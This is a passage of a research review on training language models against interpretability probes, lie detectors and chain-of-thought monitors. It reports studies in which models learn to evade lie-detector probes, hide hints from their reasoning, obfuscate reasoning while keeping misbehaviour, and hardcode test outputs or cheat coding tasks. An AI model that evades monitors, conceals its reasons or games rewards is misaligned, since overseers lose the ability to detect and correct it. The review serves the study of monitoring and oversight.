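| One probe | 14% | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The probes that chose the pairs also kept an AUC of about 0.98. Behavior and all three kinds of probe therefore agreed when probes had supplied the preferences. Training on the text classifier's preferences damaged the probes more, although that training never used the activations. Wehner and Fritz suggest that a model has to keep the features a probe responds to if it is to learn that probe's preferences. The results come from one run per method, and the toxicity rates from 100 prompts, so the classifier's lead over one probe is only three replies.

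They also sent gradients through the probe while training the model to imitate toxic comments, but this penalty had little effect on the model's behavior or the probes. The toxicity rate was 35% with the penalty and 38% without it, again a difference of three replies. The probes used in training had an AUC of 0.94 to 0.96, compared with 0.97 after training without the penalty, and new probes reached 0.96 to 0.97.

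### When the detector only grades the text

Keeping gradients out of the detector does not guarantee honest behavior. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) studies a setting where cheap human labelers prefer convincing lies to the truth. A lie detector sends suspicious answers to experts, who reject lies. In the paper's simulation, an undetected lie is worth 2 points, a truthful answer 1 and a detected lie −1. These values give a lie a 73% chance of being preferred to a truthful answer if it is undetected and a 12% chance if it is detected.

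The detector is a linear probe that reads the original model's activations and is used only to help label the data before training. Cundy and Gleave trained Llama-3.1-8B on the resulting preferences with either DPO or GRPO. With DPO, the model learned from fixed pairs and lied in fewer than 25% of its answers at realistic detection rates. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model generates its own answers. With this method, the model lied in 8% of its answers when the detector caught 95% of lies in the training data, but in more than 85% when the detector caught less than about 70%.

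At a detection rate of 70%, the lie is labeled as the better answer in only about 30% of pairs, so the labels still favor honesty on average. Reinforcement learning can produce more lying than this average suggests, because the model tries many answers and learns which kinds of lie go undetected. One model trained with a detector that caught 57% of lies ended up lying in 93% of its answers, and almost all of those lies scored below the detector's threshold. Many still scored higher than truthful answers, so a lower threshold would have caught more of them but also raised more false alarms.

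A strong KL penalty, which keeps the model close to an honest starting point, also prevented lying. At a detection rate of about 70%, increasing the penalty brought the share of lies toward zero, while a weak penalty led to about 90% undetected lies. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from Taufeeque and colleagues (2026), who used deception probes directly in reinforcement learning. Their models learned to evade the probes unless the KL penalty or the weight on the probe's score was large enough.

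Hollinsworth and colleagues repeated the lie-detector experiment on models with up to 405 billion parameters. When the detector caught 99% of lies in the training data, the share of answers that were undetected lies fell from 34% for the smallest model to 14% for the largest. Retraining the detector on the trained model's activations left these shares about the same. In the harmfulness experiments, by contrast, a new probe recovered what the original had lost. The difference makes sense if the remaining lies go undetected because of their wording and not because of a change in the activations. The strict threshold may also be part of the reason, since a lie counts as detected only if its score is at least 0.999.

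The detector also worked less well on data unlike its training data. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained detectors on another collection of lies and set them to catch 90% of the lies in their main dataset. At that setting, the detectors that used Qwen models' activations also flagged more than 30% of the dataset's truthful answers.

Incentives were more favorable in an experiment on hallucinations, or invented facts, because the task gave the model no separate reason to keep inventing them. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) had Gemma-3-12B write long factual answers. When a probe flagged a claim as probably false, the model had to maintain, retract or correct it. Other probes, applied to a frozen copy of the original model, graded the result and supplied the reward.

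The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model, but only 10 of these percentage points came from the trained model writing more accurately without corrections. Another 35 points came from inserted corrections making the rest of the answer more accurate, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. With the same monitoring and inserted corrections, the original model's hallucinations fell by roughly 31%.

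The trained model made about as many factual claims per answer as before (63.4, compared with 63.6), so it had not simply become vaguer. When Prasad and colleagues used the reward probes on the trained model's activations to choose among its corrections, the success rate was the same as with the frozen copy's activations. The original probes' readings therefore match the model's behavior here, but the main results include no test with newly fitted probes. Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied the labels for the probes and also graded the final answers, so any systematic mistakes it made would have raised the measured success as well.

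### The dispute over training on interpretability signals

Training against interpretability tools is best known as "the most forbidden technique," after the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025). Mowshowitz argues that such training may teach a model to evade the tools without improving its behavior, and that developers would then lose their means of noticing the problem. Researchers have confirmed that language models can learn to evade a probe when training rewards them for keeping a behavior while lowering the probe's score.

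Thomas McGrath of Goodfire argues the opposite in *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026). Fel and colleagues, who include McGrath, write that on this view developers can remedy underspecification by using internal representations to specify which concepts the model should rely on. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, argued in the same month that studying such training is reasonable, and Libon and colleagues agree that both its benefits and its risks need more experiments.

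Fel and colleagues accept that models can escape a probe during training, but they argue that the escapes take recognizable forms and that a new probe of the right kind can usually detect the concept again. They add that ordinary training can also make monitoring harder. The evidence for this claim is mixed. In Wehner and Fritz's experiment, training on preferences from a text classifier lowered the AUC of new probes to 0.77, but in the harmfulness experiments, DPO with a text-based judge left the original probe almost unchanged.

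The reply depends on accurate labels for the new probe. Anyone can label a toxic output by reading it, but to label a lie, someone has to know the truth and often also what the model represents as true. Developers want a lie detector because they can't always find that out. Without fresh labels, they may not notice that the old probe has failed, let alone be able to replace it.

Most of these tests also use texts that researchers prepared or collected in advance. In the reward-hacking and harmfulness experiments, a high AUC shows that the trained model still encodes the difference between good and bad behavior in text it did not write. A probe might still miss the model's own misbehavior, which may have changed in style to avoid the penalty. Results on trained models' own output are less encouraging. The hallucination probe caught about 56% of the trained model's false claims, and the lie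 detector missed nearly all the lies of the model that had learned to evade it.

Cundy and Gleave recommend keeping some monitors out of training. This protects a probe from direct optimization, but not from changes in the activations it reads. In Fel and colleagues' harmfulness experiments, the penalty acted on layer 19, but training with gradients through the score also made the original probes less accurate on other layers, from about layer 6 upward. A second probe on the same model can therefore fail along with the one used in training. A monitor that reads only the text, or reads activations from a frozen copy of the model, avoids this problem, but the model being trained can still learn to write text that the monitor misclassifies.

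## Penalizing the reasoning a language model writes

Many language models write a *chain of thought*, a passage of reasoning, before they answer. Developers can read it as an explanation of the answer and penalize bad reasons in it, such as a plan to pass a test by memorizing the expected outputs. But the reasoning is also an output, so a model can learn to write different reasoning and still give the same answer. An input gradient, by contrast, comes from the function that produces the decision, so it can't change unless that function changes.

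Penalizing the reasoning a model writes constrains its answer only as far as the answer depends on that reasoning. Suppose a prompt contains a misleading hint, and the model writes about the hint in a share *m* of its runs. Writing about the hint leads the model to give the hinted answer with probability *q*₁, and not writing about it does so with probability *q*₀. The model therefore gives the hinted answer in a share *mq*₁ + (1 − *m*)*q*₀ of runs.

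A penalty on mentioning the hint pushes *m*, the share of runs that mention it, to zero. The model then follows the hint at rate *q*₀, the rate for runs that don't mention it, instead of *q*₁, the rate for runs that do. With *m* = 0.5, *q*₁ = 0.9 and *q*₀ = 0.1, the model follows the hint in 50% of runs before the penalty and 10% after it. If *q*₁ and *q*₀ are both 0.5, the rate stays at 50%, but the reasoning no longer shows why the model gave its answer. Training can also raise *q*₀ if following the hint earns a reward.

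### Planting a hint

To test whether reasoning reveals what a model relies on, researchers usually ask a multiple-choice question twice, once with a hint that points to a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, they check whether its reasoning acknowledges the hint. Anthropic's study *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) used six kinds of hints. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that changed its answers 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. When reinforcement learning increased the models' use of hints, they mentioned using them less than 2% of the time.

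Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models. A hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with no clear relationship to model size.

| Content of the hint | Answers changed | Hint acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
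| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| A data tag gives this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone found this answer through unauthorized access | 3,232 | 79.4% |

These rates depend heavily on the method. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here, almost twice its earlier figure, which Young attributes to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgment and possible updates to the model. The table uses another language model as the judge. A second procedure, which first searched for telltale phrases, gave 82.6% overall on the same cases. For the professor hint it gave 97.3% instead of 53.9%, probably because a model can mention the professor without giving the professor's opinion as the reason for its answer.

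*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to the test itself, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a hint might prompt a model to look for arguments for one option, and those arguments might then decide the answer. The written reasoning would omit the hint but still include the arguments that decided the answer.

People who see only the final answer learn much less than people who also see the reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) used a keyword search to check 10,506 cases in which a hint had changed the answer. In 55.4% of them, the reasoning mentioned the hint but the final answer did not. The reverse happened in 0.5%.

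OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a decline in *monitorability*, which is how well a second model can infer facts about a model's behavior from what it writes. At most reasoning lengths, Astra's reasoning was less informative than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the gap came from shorter reasoning that left out or weakened the evidence about the model's behavior. But in two tests, Astra did worse even when its reasoning was long. In those tests, planted information shifted Astra's answers while its reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. In one of them, a set of health questions, Astra's final answers cited the planted information more often than Sol's did.

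### Editing the reasoning

A hint test shows whether the reasoning mentions an influence, but not whether the model uses its reasoning at all. To test that, researchers change the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, cut it off after each token and make the model answer immediately. If *p*ₖ is the probability of the model's final answer after *k* of *T* tokens, the causal importance of the reasoning is

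(1/*T*) Σₖ JS(*p*ₖ, *p*_T)

where JS measures the difference between two probabilities. A value near zero means that the model was already about as likely to give this answer before it wrote any reasoning.

Yu and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion parameters on 40 kinds of puzzles, rewarding only correct answers. Causal importance, or how much the written reasoning affects the model's answer, fell on 19 of them and ended below 0.1 on 18. They also measured whether another model could work out the answer from the reasoning alone. On puzzles that ended with low scores on both measures, a model trained to answer without reasoning was about five points more accurate than the one trained with it. On puzzles with a high score on either measure, the model trained with reasoning was 18 points more accurate. Penalizing the reasoning would have had little effect on the answers to puzzles with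 low scores on both.

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, apply gradients to the same question. They measure how strongly the answer responds to small changes in each token, then compare the prompt's share of this sensitivity with the reasoning's share. In a hint test, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of the cases where the hint changed its answer, and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 did so in 54.3%. The gradient measure ranked the models in the same order, with a smaller share on the prompt for Qwen. A different measure, which blocks the model's access to its reasoning and records how much the answer changes, ranked them in the opposite order. Two models provide little validation, and gradients can miss the effects of large changes here, as they can with images.

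### The case for and against a penalty

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) found that penalizing reasoning that reveals misbehavior can remove the evidence from the text without stopping the misbehavior. This is the same kind of relocation that can occur when a model is penalized for its heat maps.

The main argument against such a penalty is that developers lose evidence they can't easily replace. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) states that monitoring reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs. For instance, if a model deliberately does badly on a safety test, its actions may look like honest mistakes. The loss can also affect newer models, because developers train them partly on the outputs of older ones.

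However, training can change the reasoning even when it isn't penalized or rewarded directly. A reward for the answer also reinforces the reasoning that led to it, even if that reasoning contains a bad plan. If the model can't carry out the plan without writing it down (a low *q*₀), penalizing the written plan should also reduce the behavior.

A penalty is also safer if the reward for the answer doesn't favor the bad behavior. Kaufmann, Lindner and colleagues (2026) studied when developers can safely train on reasoning. According to the summary of their result in Yan and Hewitt's *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), reasoning can become obfuscated when the reward for the reasoning conflicts with the reward for the output. As with image classifiers, the outcome depends on how much worse the model would score if it gave up the bad reason. If the bad behavior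 earns more reward than an honest solution, training gives the model an incentive to keep the behavior and change only the text.

Both conditions are hard to guarantee. Developers who knew exactly which outputs deserved a reward could penalize the bad ones directly. Models can also do increasingly many tasks without written reasoning, so fewer bad plans have to appear in the text. Astra could still do many more tasks than earlier models could when OpenAI prevented it from reasoning. Its wording was also sometimes mildly euphemistic. In impossible coding tasks, Astra often described a workaround that cheated the test as ordinary restructuring of the code, while Sol more openly described it as bypassing the constraint.

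### How rewards for answers change the reasoning

Yan and Hewitt tested whether a faulty reward can make reasoning uninformative even if nobody grades the reasoning. They trained three models on three tasks, each with a reward that contradicted the instructions:

- The prompt set a word limit, but the reward went to answers that exceeded it.
- The prompt asked for a fair comparison of two responses that people liked equally, but the reward favored the one from Google's Gemini over the one from Claude.
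- The prompt asked for correct code, but the reward went to code that passed some of its ten tests and failed others.

The models learned to do what the reward favored in at least 93% of cases on the first two tasks and 59 to 67% on the third, compared with at most 15% for models trained with a correct reward. A monitor that read the reasoning flagged only 18% of the violations on average. On the first task, models reasoned mainly about staying within the word limit and then wrote up to three times that many words. Training neither penalized nor rewarded honesty, and the models continued to reason about the task in the prompt.

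Yan and Hewitt's remedy is to describe the reward in the prompt. A language model reads examples from training with their rewards and proposes descriptions of what the reward favors. The procedure keeps the description that most helps an untrained model earn the reward. Models trained with that description in the prompt began to write, for instance, that they needed to produce a buggy solution. Two measures of monitorability rose by an average of 24 and 42 points. The method makes the bad objective visible so that developers can correct the reward, but it doesn't itself remove the objective.

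Even a correct reward for answers can affect the reasoning, because the same weights produce both. If training discourages a phrase in the answer, the model may also stop using it in its reasoning. Yan and Hewitt list Drori and colleagues (2025) among those who found that pressure from a monitor makes reasoning less informative.

### Training models to state the cues they use

Developers can also train a model to reveal bad reasons. In *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025), Turpin, Arditi and colleagues used a language model to find reasoning that concealed a cue's influence and rewrite it to mention the cue. They then trained the original model on the rewritten reasoning.

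Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, extend this idea. A second model, the simulator, reads the reasoning that a model wrote for a prompt with a cue and predicts what the model would answer without it. If the prediction is wrong, the model rewrites its own reasoning until the simulator gets it right or ten attempts have failed. The loss for each example is

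*L* = −*R* log *p*(*r*⁺, *y*⁺ | *x*) − 0.4 *R* log(1 − *p*(*r*⁻, *y*⁻ | *x*))

where *x* is the prompt, *r*⁺ and *y*⁺ are reasoning and an answer that allow a correct prediction, *r*⁻ and *y*⁻ are ones that don't, and *R* is a weight. The second term is a penalty on reasoning, but it punishes concealing a reason instead of having one.

A monitor detected 87% of cue-driven answers, up from 12%, on a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, with false alarms below 3%. A model could also raise the detection rate by attributing every answer to the cue, but that would produce many false alarms. In a direct comparison, Hase and Potts's method gained 27 points on a combined measure of detection and false alarms, and Turpin and colleagues' method gained 5. In one example, the trained model first argued that eating a husband's last donut was wrong, then wrote that it would adjust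 its response to the user's opinion, and answered that eating it was fine.

The model still gives in to the user, as Hase and Potts intend, since their method does not specify what should count as a good reason. The method also helped less in some tests. For cues that argue against an option, the combined measure rose only from 53% to 57%, compared with 34% to 72% for cues that argue for one. When the simulator had to predict answers to related questions instead of questions without the cue, its accuracy improved by about two points. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) proposes a similar reward for explanations that mention the factors that changed the decision and no others.

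Jia and colleagues change how the model learns rather than what it is rewarded for. In their most successful version, only the reasoning tokens directly update the model's weights. They trained a model to repair code and rewarded it for passing visible tests. With both ordinary training and their method, models learned to hardcode the expected outputs, and only about 32% of solutions passed hidden tests. But the reasoning often revealed the hardcoding under their method, and almost never did under ordinary training.

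On arithmetic problems with a hint that was right 75% of the time, the method made the model mention the hint more often and improved its accuracy when the hint was wrong, so it seems to have reduced the model's reliance on the hint. A third model, trained on mathematics without hints, followed wrong hints in later tests as often as an ordinarily trained model did, but mentioned them far more often in its reasoning.

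### Rewarding sound steps

In mathematics and programming, developers can check reasoning for errors as well as for honesty. Young cites work by Lightman and colleagues in which feedback on each step of a mathematical solution led to better results than feedback on the final answer alone. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) surveys many methods of this kind, including one for code that rewards good reasoning only if the finished program is correct, so that persuasive reasoning can't make up for a wrong result.

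A model can reach an answer first and then write a valid derivation, so correct steps are not necessarily the ones that produced the answer. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that reward hacking persists even with supervision of individual steps.

Yu and colleagues therefore add a reward either for causal importance or for reasoning that is sufficient on its own. To test sufficiency, a verifier answers once from the reasoning alone and once from the reasoning plus the question, and the model gets the reward if the two answers match. Rewarding one property generally improved the other, and accuracy stayed about the same. A model could earn the sufficiency reward by copying the question into its reasoning, but the gains remained when Yu and colleagues removed paraphrases of the question before testing. Training on worked solutions beforehand also helped. With 64 of them,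 causal importance on eight difficult puzzles ended at about 0.4, compared with 0.05 without any.

### Keeping training pressure off the reasoning

Leading developers say they avoid training directly on the reasoning. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* refers to the company's ongoing commitment not to apply optimization pressure directly to the reasoning of its frontier models. Anthropic (2025) added a paragraph to the Claude Opus 4.5 system card in December to clarify that it had continued "refraining from training on the model's chain of thought."

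Both companies have broken this rule by accident. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety research organization Redwood Research, reports that a technical error exposed the reasoning to the reward function in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and Opus 4.6 had a separate, smaller incident. Redwood suggests changing only the reasoning in a sample of episodes to check whether the reward changes.

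OpenAI found that some of its graders had also seen the reasoning, including one used in 1.5% of episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking. It concluded that this probably had little effect on monitorability. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees, because access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on rewards and the monitorability scores stayed fairly constant. However, these tests could miss a narrow effect. If a model mentioned misaligned goals in 0.1% of the affected episodes and lost reward only there, it might learn to stop mentioning them without its score changing. The reviewer puts the chance that training suppressed something like this at roughly 3%.

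The review also warns against focusing too much on direct training on the reasoning, since rewarding outputs and imitating earlier models may do more damage. Astra gives some support to this view. Its reasoning became harder to monitor, although OpenAI is "fairly confident" that there was no significant direct grading of it. OpenAI is now looking for training methods that encourage informative reasoning without giving models an incentive to obscure it. It is also investigating monitors that read activations, which bring back the dispute over training against probes.
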